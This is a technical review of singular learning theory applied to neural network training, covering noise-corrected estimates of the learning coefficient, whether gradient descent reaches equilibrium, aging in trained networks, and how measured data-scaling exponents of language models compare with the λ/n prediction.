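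Cai's correction, the Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE), evaluates the loss on several independent batches at each recorded position. It uses the scatter among those batches to estimate how much of the variance is noise, then subtracts that amount. On the same test, SIVE gave 0.58, compared with an expected 0.55 at that step size. The correction takes a lot of computation. For the digit classifiers, Cai used 512 batches of 64 examples at every recorded position, or 32,768 loss evaluations (own calculation).

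The correction changed the apparent course of training. Cai trained five digit classifiers and found the following averages.

| Epoch | Mean-based estimate | Uncorrected variance | SIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

In all five networks, SIVE rose between epochs 40 and 100 while the uncorrected estimate fell. Noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected value at epoch 40, so ignoring it would have reversed the conclusion. The rise is not clear evidence of growing complexity, because only two of the five networks still showed it after Cai removed the part of the loss variation that a straight slope would explain.

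SIVE gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the loss along the actual walk, even if that walk sampled the posterior poorly. It does not correct for a large step size, a short walk, a strong penalty or a remaining slope. At epoch 100, the mean-based estimate is still 1.6 times the SIVE value, which suggests that the penalty or a remaining slope has a strong influence.

Preconditioning gives each direction its own step size, which helps when a walk is too short to reach equilibrium in every direction. If the steps were inversely proportional to curvature, the directions with curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 in the earlier example would all reach equilibrium together, and the walk with t = 50 would give the full 1.5 (own calculation). The program must scale the injected noise to match, or the walk will sample a different distribution.

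Lau and colleagues tried preconditioning on a small network of rectified-linear units. They multiplied one layer's weights by a factor and divided the next layer's by the same factor, which greatly changes the curvatures but not the function the network computes. The estimates stayed the same within statistical error as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. They set the step sizes by hand, using the known factor. For an ordinary trained network, the sampler would have to learn suitable step sizes as it runs. Faster sampling would also carry it further down any slope that remains in the loss after training.

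## Measurements: whether training reaches equilibrium

Watanabe's theory describes training only if repeated runs settle into a distribution over parameters that no longer depends on where they started. That distribution must also be the posterior, or at least a Gibbs posterior at some other temperature.

Whether training reaches equilibrium can depend on what one measures. Swapping two hidden units and their connections leaves a network's function unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, equivalent arrangements. No run will visit them all, so the weights of a single run can't reach equilibrium over the whole parameter space. The network's function still could, because it is the same in every arrangement. The weights could also reach equilibrium within one neighbourhood, which is enough for a local learning coefficient to describe how they spread there. To predict from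 free energy which neighbourhood a run ends in, the odds between neighbourhoods must also match those at equilibrium.

### The stationary state near a minimum

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, a set of online notes, credits Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) with showing that gradient descent at a constant learning rate approximately samples a posterior. The notes assume a quadratic minimum with Hessian H. A batch of B examples gives a gradient whose error has covariance C/B, where C is the covariance for one example. The noise spreads the runs out and the slope pulls them back, until their covariance Σ satisfies

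HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C

If the model can represent the truth, C equals H at the minimum and Σ is η/(2B) times the identity matrix, so the runs spread equally in every direction. The posterior has variance 1/(nh) in a direction with curvature h. The two variances are equal when η = 2B/(nh), so a single learning rate can match them for only one value of h (own calculation).

In the notes' first simulation, the model estimates the mean and standard deviation of 200 normally distributed numbers, with batches of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1. The distribution of the parameters closely matches the posterior. The match can't be exact, because the curvature is 1 for the mean and 2 for the logarithm of the standard deviation, so the logarithm should have about twice its posterior variance (own calculation). A second simulation fits a singular model, a mixture of two normal distributions with an unknown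 weight a and an unknown position b. The best fit is a = 0.49 and b = 0.14, but the parameters average 0.31 and 0.20 over the run, so a normal distribution centred on the best fit describes the parameters' distribution badly.

Suppose a one-pass run takes K steps at a constant learning rate η on fresh batches of size B, so that n = KB. The stationary variance exceeds the posterior variance in directions whose curvature h makes ηKh greater than 2. In those directions, the run has shrunk its starting distance from the minimum by a factor of at least e² (about 7.4). So wherever the run has come close to settling, it is more spread out than the posterior. With Olmo 3 7B's batch size and number of steps, the variance in a direction with curvature 1 would be about 210 times the posterior's at the peak learning rate and about 21 times at the final learning rate (own calculation, assuming plain gradient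 descent and independent tokens).

The excess loss also differs. At the stationary state it is η tr H/(4B), whereas the spread of a regular posterior adds d/(2n) on average (own calculation). The first depends on the size of the curvatures and the second on their number, so one cannot infer the learning coefficient from an optimizer's noise floor, even at a quadratic minimum.

### Steady states with currents

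The distribution of weights across training runs can stay constant while the individual runs keep circulating. Chaudhari and Soatto (2018) claim in their title that stochastic gradient descent "converges to limit cycles for deep networks". A quadratic loss with two weights is enough to produce a circulating current, though not a strict cycle.

Suppose the curvatures are 1 and 3, and the gradient errors in the two weights have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. The equation for Σ has a solution, so there is a stationary Gaussian. But its contours are not contours of the loss, so it is not a Gibbs posterior at any temperature. On average, the runs also flow around these contours, making one full turn in about 13 units of training time. This current vanishes only when H and C have the same principal directions, as they do when C equals H (own calculation). A stationary state with a current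 still counts as an equilibrium of the distribution, although physicists would call it a non-equilibrium steady state.

### A tempered posterior, if there is a steady state

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to include degenerate minima. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where movement is slow because much of the volume is hard to reach. In ordinary diffusion the distance from the start grows as t^(1/2). In their model it grows as

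t^(d_s/(2λ))

where the spectral dimension d_s measures how fast the process spreads to new states. If the loss is minus a log-probability and a steady state exists, their theory gives a distribution proportional to exp(−cL_n/D), where c is a constant and

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

This is a Gibbs posterior with a flat prior and nβ = c/D. The length ξ is the scale at which one measures the movement. On this account, training favours some regions more than the posterior does because training can't easily reach the others.

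To test the result, they trained many small networks on an artificial two-class problem, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the share of runs in each cluster with the share of SGLD samples. After they tempered the distribution with ξ = 0.5, the shares almost agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. But they chose ξ by checking how well different values fitted the distribution of the trained networks, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting.

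The formula for D is hard to apply to the paper's larger models. At ξ = 0.5, the paper's values of λ and d_s give D ≈ 2 for a language model with 1 million parameters and D ≈ 10⁷⁵ for the image classifier ResNet-18 (own calculation). One could choose a different ξ for each network, but the temperature is so sensitive to ξ that it would then predict little.

They also report that d_s never exceeds λ, as the theory requires. However, they computed d_s by multiplying the measured growth exponent of the distance by 2λ, so the inequality holds for any λ whenever the distance grows no faster than t^(1/2) (own calculation). Their result confirms that movement slows down, but not that the learning coefficient causes the slowdown.

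This slow movement is also evidence against a steady state in some of the runs. For the smallest language model, the distance grew as t^0.33, so it would roughly double again over a run ten times as long. If the weights had settled within a bounded region, the distance would stop growing. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume an approximate steady state and leave the time needed to reach it to future work. In the conference abstract (2026), they qualify the result with "if it exists". They also continued training language models that had already converged, so these tests don't cover a single pass from random weights.

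### Long times and weak noise

Watanabe's formulas describe the posterior as nβ goes to infinity, which corresponds to noise going to zero. Equilibrium is the limit as time goes to infinity. The result can depend on which limit one takes first.

The loss (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴ is zero at w = −1, where λ = ½, and at w = 1, where λ = ¼. If the noise stays fixed while time goes to infinity, the distribution of runs converges to the posterior. As nβ then grows, the posterior concentrates at w = 1, the more degenerate minimum. If the noise vanishes first, a run that starts at w = −1 stays there forever. The barrier between the minima has height 1.4, and the time to cross it grows as exp(1.4nβ), which is about a million at nβ = 10 and 10⁶¹ at nβ = 100 (own calculation).

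A run can reach more degenerate points without crossing a barrier if a path of minimum loss leads there. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies gradient descent with weak noise of equal strength in all directions, starting at a point where the loss is already zero. One example is the loss w₁⁴w₂², which is zero on both axes. Around the w₁ axis, the low-loss channel has width proportional to 1/w₁². A run drifts towards the origin, where the channel is wider, even though the loss is zero all along the axis. It then stays on the w₂ axis, where λ is ¼, compared with ½ on the w₁ axis.

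Larsson's results suggest that the process moves to ever more singular regions and stops at the most singular one it can reach without leaving the zero set. He identifies this candidate limit but does not prove that the process converges to it. The preference for low λ resembles the posterior's, but the starting point determines which regions the process can reach. The result doesn't cover training that hasn't reached a minimum, and Larsson raises the extension to near-minimizers as an open question.

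### Barriers and bottlenecks

These examples involve two kinds of delay. At a barrier, the noise must push w uphill, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the noise level. If the height is 20 times the noise level, the factor is e²⁰, or about 500 million, and halving the noise level squares that factor. At a bottleneck, w can move without climbing, but few paths lead onward, so it wanders for a long time before finding one. Physicists call this slowing entropic. Halving the noise variance roughly doubles the time a random walk takes to cross a flat region (own calculation).

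Training runs are too short for almost any barrier crossing. In a region with curvature near 1, η/(2B) acts as the temperature. At Olmo 3 7B's peak learning rate, it is about 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ if every token in a batch is independent, and 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ in the noisiest case, where all the tokens in a sequence have the same gradient error. Even in that case, crossing a barrier of 0.001 nats would take a time of order e³⁴⁰⁰ (own calculation).

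Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, reach a similar conclusion from the general theory. Known bounds on the mixing time grow exponentially in 1/η, far beyond any training budget. But Li, Lyu and Arora found that some networks seemed to reach equilibrium quickly, at least in the functions those networks compute.

### The weight-decay time scale

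Their explanation concerns networks with normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. In such a network, multiplying a layer's weights w by a positive constant doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to w, and its size is inversely proportional to the length of w. Each gradient step lengthens w slightly, while weight decay, with coefficient δ, shortens it by a fraction ηδ.

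Let s be the typical size of the gradient when w has length 1. A gradient step then adds η²s²/|w|² to the squared length, and weight decay removes about 2ηδ|w|². The two balance when

|w|⁴ = ηs²/(2δ)

At this length, each step turns w by an angle of about √(2ηδ). The balance is stable, because any initial difference in |w|⁴ shrinks in proportion to exp(−4ηδt), where t is the number of steps. Li and colleagues call the product ηδ the intrinsic learning rate. They conjecture that the network's outputs also stop depending on the starting weights after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηδ), and that the equilibrium depends on η and δ only through their product.

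They tested this on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, running each of three schedules 500 times. The schedules started with different learning rates or weight decay but had the same intrinsic learning rate from epoch 81. From then on, their average errors were nearly the same. The distributions of predictions on individual test images also agreed more closely as the number of runs increased. In these runs ηδ was eventually 0.01, which gives a time scale of only 100 steps (own calculation).

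In another test, they trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with five random schedules for 500 epochs, then switched all five runs to the same settings, after which their accuracies and weight lengths converged. In a third experiment, they disturbed the equilibrium in another image classifier by reducing the learning rate tenfold and raising weight decay tenfold. The recovery time was almost proportional to 1/(ηδ).

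Although the measured behaviour looked stationary, the weights had reached neither a global equilibrium nor a simple local one. In a long run of the residual network, the distance between the weights at two epochs kept increasing with the time between them. If the weights had settled around one minimum, the distance would have levelled off. It eventually became about as large as the length of the weight vector, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.5, whereas unrelated vectors would have a similarity near zero (own calculation). Averaging two sets of weights from the same run improved accuracy by about 2%, but earlier studies found no such improvement for weights from different starts.

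Other results also distinguish the behaviour of the weights from that of the learned function. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that the weights cannot generally be expected to have a unique long-run distribution, but that some statistics of the learned function can converge in distribution regardless of where training starts. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive a posterior for a one-layer attention network that learns to copy the previous token. The posterior predicts a sudden transition at about 300 training examples, which they report confirming both by Bayesian sampling and by training with Adam. This suggests that an optimizer can reproduce a feature of the posterior without sampling all the weights. However, the task is much simpler than language modelling, and the posterior is for a fixed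 dataset.

### What this time scale implies for a long run

With a learning rate η of 0.0003 and weight decay δ of 0.1, 1/(ηδ) is about 33,000 steps. Olmo 3 7B's run of 1.41 million steps was 42 times as long. If weight decay stayed at 0.1 and the learning rate followed a plain cosine schedule, the sum of ηδ over the run is about 23. By this measure, the run was more than long enough for the influence of the initial weights to fade (own calculation).

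The same number also describes a memory of recent data. Let u_k be the rescaled gradient that the optimizer subtracts at step k. Unrolling the updates at constant η and δ gives

w_K = (1 − ηδ)^K w_0 − η Σ_k (1 − ηδ)^(K−k) u_k

The starting weights w_0 and each past update fade by a factor of e in about 1/(ηδ) steps, so they fade more slowly as the learning rate η falls. At the end of the Olmo run, an update had to be about 265,000 steps old, or 1.1 trillion tokens back, to have faded by that factor (own calculation). If the network still retained anything it had learned much earlier, later updates must have renewed it.

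The start can still matter after this fading, because every later update depends on the weights at that moment. If the first steps push one hidden unit towards a feature, later gradients can keep reinforcing that feature. Li and colleagues conjecture that such early differences eventually stop affecting the outputs, which goes further than the formula. All the experiments described here that support the conjecture used image classifiers and many passes over the data. Li and colleagues extend it to Adam, but transformers are only partly insensitive to the scale of their weights.

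The equilibrium also changes as the learning rate falls. Over the last 265,000 steps, the learning rate would have fallen from about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the equilibrium for ηδ would have changed within a single memory length (own calculation). A sharp drop has a stronger effect. When η falls tenfold, the effective step size also falls tenfold at first, then rises as the weights shorten, until it is about a third of its old value. Li and colleagues observe that test error rises along with the effective step size. They therefore recommend reaching equilibrium, then lowering the learning rate and stopping soon afterwards, which means that even under their conjecture the best final network is deliberately out of equilibrium.

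### How to detect aging

Physicists test for equilibrium by comparing a system with itself at two times. They wait until time t_w, record the state, and measure how far the system has moved after a further time t. For a network with d weights, the usual measure is the mean squared displacement

Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/d)|w(t_w + t) − w(t_w)|²

At equilibrium, the average movement depends on t but not on t_w. If the movement slows as t_w grows, the system is aging. Glasses age because they keep relaxing after rapid cooling without reaching equilibrium in any practical time.

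Aging can occur without barriers or noise. Under gradient flow on w⁴, w falls as t^(−1/2), so halving it from time t_w takes another 3t_w (own calculation). On w², the halving time is constant. A falling learning rate can produce the same effect as aging because it shortens the steps, so a test needs a constant learning rate to rule out that cause.

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) ran such a test on four types of network: one with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, one with three fully connected layers and about 90,000 weights, a convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, and ResNet-18, with about 20 million. They trained the networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using stochastic gradient descent at a constant learning rate. Most runs continued long after the network classified every training image correctly.

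The loss stayed roughly constant until a time t₁, then fell approximately in proportion to the logarithm of time until t₂, when it was close to zero. After that it changed little. Before t₁, the displacement curves for different waiting times coincided. Between t₁ and t₂, the weights took longer to move the older the run was. After t₂, the curves coincided again once Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided them by the variance of the gradient noise at the waiting time.

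Aging therefore stopped when the networks had almost finished fitting the data. The weights kept moving, diffusing among parameter values with nearly zero loss. This conclusion is weaker for ResNet-18, whose run was too short to show a clear final period. In even larger networks the curves coincided less well, which Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute to their estimate of the noise. They averaged the displacement curves over eight starting points for the fully connected network and two for ResNet-18, and used single runs for the other two networks.

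They attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions rather than to barriers. Their best evidence is that the network with 10,000 hidden units also aged, even though theory suggests that such a wide network has no barriers. For comparison, they used the spherical 3-spin model, a standard theoretical glass. It ages as its energy falls, but it gets stuck well above the lowest energy and keeps aging there.

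When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut that network's hidden layer to 10 units, its behavior looked much more like the glass's. The smaller network could not fit CIFAR-10, and its loss seemed to level off above zero. The displacement curves coincided at short times, as if the weights were trapped, but later separated according to the waiting time, and the aging did not end. They conjecture that a phase transition separates under-parameterized networks, which are too small to fit their training data, from over-parameterized ones.

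### Later comparisons with glasses

Later work supports the division but weakens the analogy with glass. *Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that in small networks the relaxation time grows with age, but less than proportionally. The exponent of this growth was about the same for different architectures with equal numbers of parameters. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024), which relied on single runs of two-layer networks, reports persistent aging in under-parameterized recurrent networks and interrupted aging in over-parameterized ones.

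Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, trained about ten thousand networks, many for more than a hundred processor-hours each. Their main networks had six hidden layers and 4,830 to 34,522 weights, and learned to tell even digits from odd ones. After an initial period of ordinary training, Kerr Winter and Janssen added Gaussian noise of a chosen temperature to full-batch gradient descent and measured how long a tenth of the weights took to move by more than a small amount.

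At high temperature, the relaxation time was inversely proportional to the temperature and did not depend on the network's age. At low temperature, under-parameterized networks and networks with a penalty on large weights aged, but over-parameterized networks without a penalty did not. The waiting times, from 20,000 to 150,000 steps, covered too narrow a range to establish how the relaxation time grows.

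Two typical signs of a glass were missing. The relaxation time did not diverge at any temperature above zero, and the weights were not temporarily confined to a small region before escaping. In the networks that aged, the relaxation time at low temperature was the same as with no noise. Without noise, weights can only move downhill, so the aging in these networks looks more like unfinished descent along gentle slopes than hopping between minima (own inference).

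The over-parameterized results probably don't apply to language models. Kerr Winter and Janssen's networks could fit their data when they had more than about 0.18 weights per example, whereas Olmo 3 7B had 0.0012 parameters per training token (own calculation). The tasks are too different for the threshold to carry over exactly, but a language model trained on trillions of tokens can't bring its loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. It therefore can't enter the final period that Baity-Jesi and colleagues observed, when the loss had almost vanished. Weight decay also makes it more like the penalized networks, which aged.

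None of these experiments measured aging or mixing in a language model during a single pass over its data. One could take checkpoints of different ages, continue training each on fresh text at the same constant learning rate, and compare their displacement curves, which would have to exclude the first stretch after the learning rate changed. Separately, runs from different random starts would show whether the outputs still depend on the starting point. Matching losses would not be enough to rule out such dependence, since two networks can have the same average loss and still make different predictions.

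### Does stopping early simplify a network?

One informal proposal is that stopping training before it reaches equilibrium lowers the effective number of parameters. Many functions reach the loss at which training stops, so the network would behave like a singular model with a lower learning coefficient.

The first step of this argument is too weak, because sharing a loss value with many other parameters does not make a network simpler. In both regular and singular models, a surface of dimension d − 1 with exactly the same loss passes through any w where the gradient is not zero (own calculation).

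A quadratic loss gives the proposal a more precise meaning. After training time t, gradient flow has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−ht) of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature h. Adding up these fractions gives an effective number of fitted directions. For the earlier example of 1,000 directions with curvatures spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 1, this number is about 436 at t = 233, roughly the training time of Olmo 3 7B without weight decay. Training ten times longer would raise it to about 603 (own calculation). Stopping early reduces the effective number but doesn't change λ, which is a property of the minimum and stays at 500 throughout.

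The amount of data determines whether the reduction helps. Fitting one more direction adds about 1/(2n) to the expected loss through sampling error, while leaving it at a distance D from the minimum adds ½hD². Stopping before a direction is learned therefore lowers the expected loss only if hD² is below 1/n. With 1,000 examples and D = 1, the curvature h must be below 0.001, so early stopping can prevent overfitting when a network goes through a small dataset many times. With 5.93 trillion tokens and D as small as 0.01, h must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A run as long as Olmo 3 7B's would leave much steeper directions unfinished, with curvatures up to about 0.004 (own calculation). In that case, stopping adds far more loss through missed learning than it removes through reduced sampling error.

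Estimates of λ don't clearly support the proposal either. In Cai's digit classifiers, the noise-corrected estimate was highest after the first epoch, when the networks were least trained, but a remaining slope may have inflated it. A fairer test would use the same sampler settings for every network and remove the effect of the slope before comparing them.

A variant of the proposal applies the theory from the point where gradient noise, rather than a minimum, stops the loss from falling. Parameters would then count as equivalent if their losses differ too little to be distinguished under the noise. This is a reasonable definition of resolution, but it depends on the learning rate and batch size. Lowering the learning rate lets the loss fall again, as the formula η tr H/(4B) implies, so a network at its noise floor can still learn.

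## Observed scaling laws against the λ/n prediction

If the λ/n law described how language models improve with data, doubling the data would halve the excess loss, and the data exponent, the power with which excess loss falls as data grows, would be 1. Most exponents fitted to language models lie between about 0.1 and 0.5.

### Measured data exponents

To measure the exponent, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to the final losses. For d parameters and n tokens, the most common formula is

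L(d, n) = E + A/d^c + B/n^b

E is a floor that remains at any scale. The second term shrinks as models grow, and the third, the data term, shrinks as they train on more text. The data exponent is b.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) published an influential early fit in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained a 36-layer model on fixed subsets of a web-text collection, stopped each run when the test loss no longer fell, and found an exponent of 0.095. Their formula has no floor, so the exponent describes the whole loss, including the part that can't be reduced. That explains much of the difference from later fits. If the loss had the floor and data term of the 2024 re-fit described below, the whole loss would appear to fall with an exponent of 0.14 near 1 billion tokens and 0.07 near 10 billion (own calculation).

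Kaplan and colleagues also fitted loss curves from training runs on practically unlimited data. The loss above the model's converged value fell with an exponent of 0.76. This is much closer to the predicted 1, but it describes how loss falls with the number of optimizer steps, converted to the number needed with very large batches, rather than with the number of tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, mostly in a single pass, and found b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of these runs from a published figure and fitted them again, which gave b = 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02. The original fitting program had stopped before it converged, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28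 had made the published formula even worse.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) varied the amount of data at a fixed model size. For two-layer transformers, the data exponent was about 0.5 on both ordinary text and simpler datasets.

| Fit | Exponent | Increase needed to halve the fitted term (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| λ/n | 1 | 2 times the data |
| Kaplan, training steps | 0.76 | 2.5 times the steps |
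| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | about 0.5 | 4 times the data |
| Besiroglu | 0.366 | 6.7 times the data |
| Hoffmann | 0.28 | 12 times the data |
| Kaplan, dataset size | 0.095 | about 1,500 times the data |

The exponent can be much lower for other kinds of data. *Predict before you train* (2026) used the same formula as Hoffmann and colleagues and found an exponent of 0.059 for particle jets, or at most about 0.09 if the floor is allowed to vary. A law with one universal exponent therefore cannot describe both text and jets.

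### What the data term measures

Hoffmann and colleagues justify their formula by splitting a trained model's loss into three parts: the entropy of text, the gap between the true distribution and the best model with d parameters, and the gap between that best model and the one that training produced. They attribute the last gap, which is the data term, to training that stops before convergence, after finitely many steps on a finite sample. The data term therefore combines the sampling error that λ/n describes with loss that further gradient descent would have removed. They expected an exponent of at most ½, based on the theory of stochastic gradient methods, whereas λ/n has an exponent of 1.

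The term also describes differences between separate runs, each with its own learning-rate schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of the run, because a schedule more than 25% longer than the run made the final loss noticeably worse. The loss halfway through a long run would therefore lie above the fitted curve.

Neither of the two common formulas can test λ/n properly, because each one fixes in advance what happens when a model of a given size receives more and more data. In Hoffmann's formula the exponent is b at every model size. The joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues is

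L(d, n) = [(d_c/d)^(c/b) + n_c/n]^b

where d_c and n_c are fitted constants. At fixed d and large n, its excess loss falls as 1/n, just as λ/n would. They chose this form because overfitting should follow the variance of the dataset, but they called the principle speculative.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the fitted coefficient of 1/n, which should equal λ, is about 1.2 billion, while λ can be at most 0.5 billion (own calculation). These runs reused a fixed dataset and stopped before overfitting, which is closer to the theory's statistical setting than one-pass training is. The agreement in order of magnitude is mildly encouraging, although the 1/n dependence was assumed rather than found.

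### The Chinchilla calculation

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. If its data term were λ/n, multiplying it by the number of tokens would give λ, which cannot exceed d/2 = 3.5 × 10¹⁰ (own calculation).

| Fit | Data term, nats per token | Data term × tokens | Multiple of d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, exponent 0.28 | 0.163 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 6.5 |
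| Hoffmann, exponent 0.2849 | 0.142 | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 5.7 |
| Besiroglu | 0.075 | 1.05 × 10¹¹ | 3.0 |

Even the re-fit gives three times the largest possible coefficient, though the exact factor is uncertain. Chinchilla was trained on nearly three times as many tokens as the longest run in the fit, so the value is an extrapolation. Changing the exponent by one standard error, with B held fixed, would change the data term by a factor of 1.75. Also, λ/n applies to the posterior average, and a single draw can have twice that error, which would reduce the factor from three to 1.5.

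Dependence between tokens is harder to assess. It would not matter for a model with exactly the right conditional probabilities, because the gradient error on each token averages to zero given the tokens before it. A real model makes related errors throughout a document, and the excess loss then grows in proportion to the variance of the summed gradient (own calculation). This dependence could plausibly account for a factor of three.

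The trend with n is stronger evidence than the single value, because dependence between tokens would only change the result by a roughly constant factor. If the data term is λ/n, its product with n should stay constant for a fixed model, but in the re-fit the product grows as n^0.63. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it passes d/2 at about 250 billion tokens and keeps rising (own calculation). This argument assumes that b is the same at every model size, which nobody has tested far beyond the usual ratios of data to parameters.

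### How many small transitions make a power law

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, points out that models with finitely many parameters normally give exponents of ½ or 1, depending on the kind of loss. He conjectures that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, and he builds the simplest example he can. Each example contains one pattern, and the pattern determines its label. The learner is a lookup table, so it makes an error exactly when it meets a pattern for the first time. If pattern k has frequency f_k, the expected error after n examples is

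Σ_k f_k(1 − f_k)^n

A pattern much more common than 1/n has almost certainly appeared, while one much rarer probably hasn't. Suppose that f_k is proportional to k^(−(1+a)). The learner then knows roughly the first K patterns, where K is proportional to n^(1/(1+a)). The frequencies of all later patterns add up to something proportional to K^(−a), so the error falls as

n^(−a/(1+a))

An exponent of 0.28 requires *a* ≈ 0.39, and the re-fit's exponent of 0.366 requires *a* ≈ 0.58 (own calculation). The spread of frequencies is essential to the power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's model with one in which a hidden hierarchy of rules generates the data. In the hierarchical model, the learning curve is a sigmoid with a single drop.

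One can apply the free energy formula to the same picture (own calculation). Suppose that learning a pattern reduces the loss by Δ nats each time the pattern occurs and adds λ₁ to the learning coefficient. The posterior should favour learning pattern k once the total reduction, nf_kΔ, exceeds the penalty, λ₁ log n. Each pattern then produces one of the transitions between simpler and more accurate solutions that the formula predicts. With K patterns learned after n examples, the coefficient is λ₁K, which grows with n. With a = 0.39, ten times as much data multiplies K by about 5, apart from logarithmic factors, so λ/n falls by a factor of only 1.9 instead of 10.

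The patterns that are still missing contribute more to the loss than the sampling error, λ₁K/n, by a factor of (log n)/a, which is about 48 for Chinchilla (a = 0.58). If the data term divides in this way, only about a fiftieth of it is sampling error. The implied coefficient then drops from 1.05 × 10¹¹ to about 2 × 10⁹, which is 3% of the number of parameters and well below the limit (own calculation).

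In this account, the free energy still determines which patterns are worth learning, but the asymptotic λ/n law does not predict the scaling exponent. The exponent a/(1+a) comes entirely from the pattern frequencies, and λ₁ affects only the constant factor. A lookup table with no posterior gives the same exponent. If a model could hold only finitely many patterns, λ/n would describe the loss once the model had learned the last one, but until then it describes only a small part of the loss.

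In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that real language models learn this way, acquiring discrete pieces of knowledge or skill in order of frequency. If each piece needs the same number of parameters, the parameter exponent is a. They derive a data exponent of a/(1+a) for training on repeated data, assuming that each piece needs a minimum number of examples. They derive the same exponent for one-pass training, assuming that the number of steps needed to learn a piece is inversely proportional to its frequency.

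Michaud and colleagues tested one-pass training on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed the power law with a = 0.4. In each subtask, a network had to compute whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average over subtasks fell smoothly. The exponent for the average was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Rare subtasks took fewer steps to learn than expected, with the number of steps proportional to f_k^(−0.81), but this raises the prediction only to 0.35. The remaining gap may be due to the list of subtasks ending at 500, since the loss falls faster without a long tail. With ten subtasks learned, this finite list would give a local exponent of about 0.45 (own calculation).

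For language models, the evidence is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, which implies a data exponent of 0.077, but the exponents of the training curves ranged from 0.037 to 0.06. Predictions of most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than in one jump. They also compared exponents across earlier studies and judged the results too messy to be conclusive, though Hoffmann's exponents were slightly closer to their relation than to equal exponents for data and parameters. In the re-fit, the exponents are closer to equal. Under Michaud and colleagues' relation, its parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.26, about five standard errors below the measured 0.366 (own calculation). Either the frequencies don't explain the data exponent or different pieces need different numbers of parameters.

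### Exponents from the spectrum of the data

Another family of theories replaces discrete patterns with directions in a linear regression. Li and Maddison (2026) describe the common set-up in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*. Direction i has curvature proportional to i^(−q), and the loss that training can remove along it is initially proportional to i^(−p). A model with d parameters can use only d directions, which leaves a loss proportional to d^(−(p−1)).

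After k steps at a constant learning rate η, gradient descent has learned the directions with curvature above about 1/(ηk), which are roughly the first (ηk)^(1/q). The loss left in the others is proportional to

k^(−(p−1)/q)

If the batch size is fixed, n is proportional to k, so the data exponent is (p − 1)/q. Hutter's patterns correspond to p = q = 1 + a, because a pattern's frequency determines both its curvature and its share of the loss (own calculation).

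Several groups, including Lin and colleagues (2025), have analysed versions of this model. According to Li and Maddison, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) derived the two power laws in the Hoffmann formula by following gradient flow. Paquette and colleagues (2025) analysed stochastic gradient descent, where mini-batch noise produces several regimes with different formulas and adds a variance term that the Hoffmann formula lacks.

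None of these exponents depends on the learning coefficient λ. Every direction has positive curvature, so λ is d/2 for any p and q, and the same λ is compatible with any data exponent (own calculation).

The parameter exponent p − 1 depends on the data and on the features the model can use, but not on the optimizer. The data exponent depends on all three. The table gives the exponents for p = 1.4 and q = 3, values chosen so that the rows differ (own calculation).

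| Learner | Data exponent | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with the correct prior and noisy labels | (p − 1)/p | 0.29 |
| Gradient descent, constant learning rate | (p − 1)/q | 0.13 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate falling as 1/√n for longer runs | (p − 1)/(2q) | 0.07 |
| Steps divided by the square root of the curvature | 2(p − 1)/q | 0.27 |

The third row matters because some schedules for longer runs start from a lower rate. The last row is an idealized version of Adam that can rescale each direction separately. No optimizer can beat the first row for long, because label noise eventually limits every learner. When p = q, the first two rows coincide, so one could not tell from a measured exponent whether the network was limited by its optimizer or by its data.

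Applying the model to the re-fit gives p = 1.35 and q = 0.95. The measured exponent of 0.366 then exceeds the Bayesian limit of 0.26, which is possible only if noise does not yet limit the loss (own calculation). That would fit the view that the data term is mostly due to unfinished learning, although this interpretation takes a linear model of a transformer rather literally.

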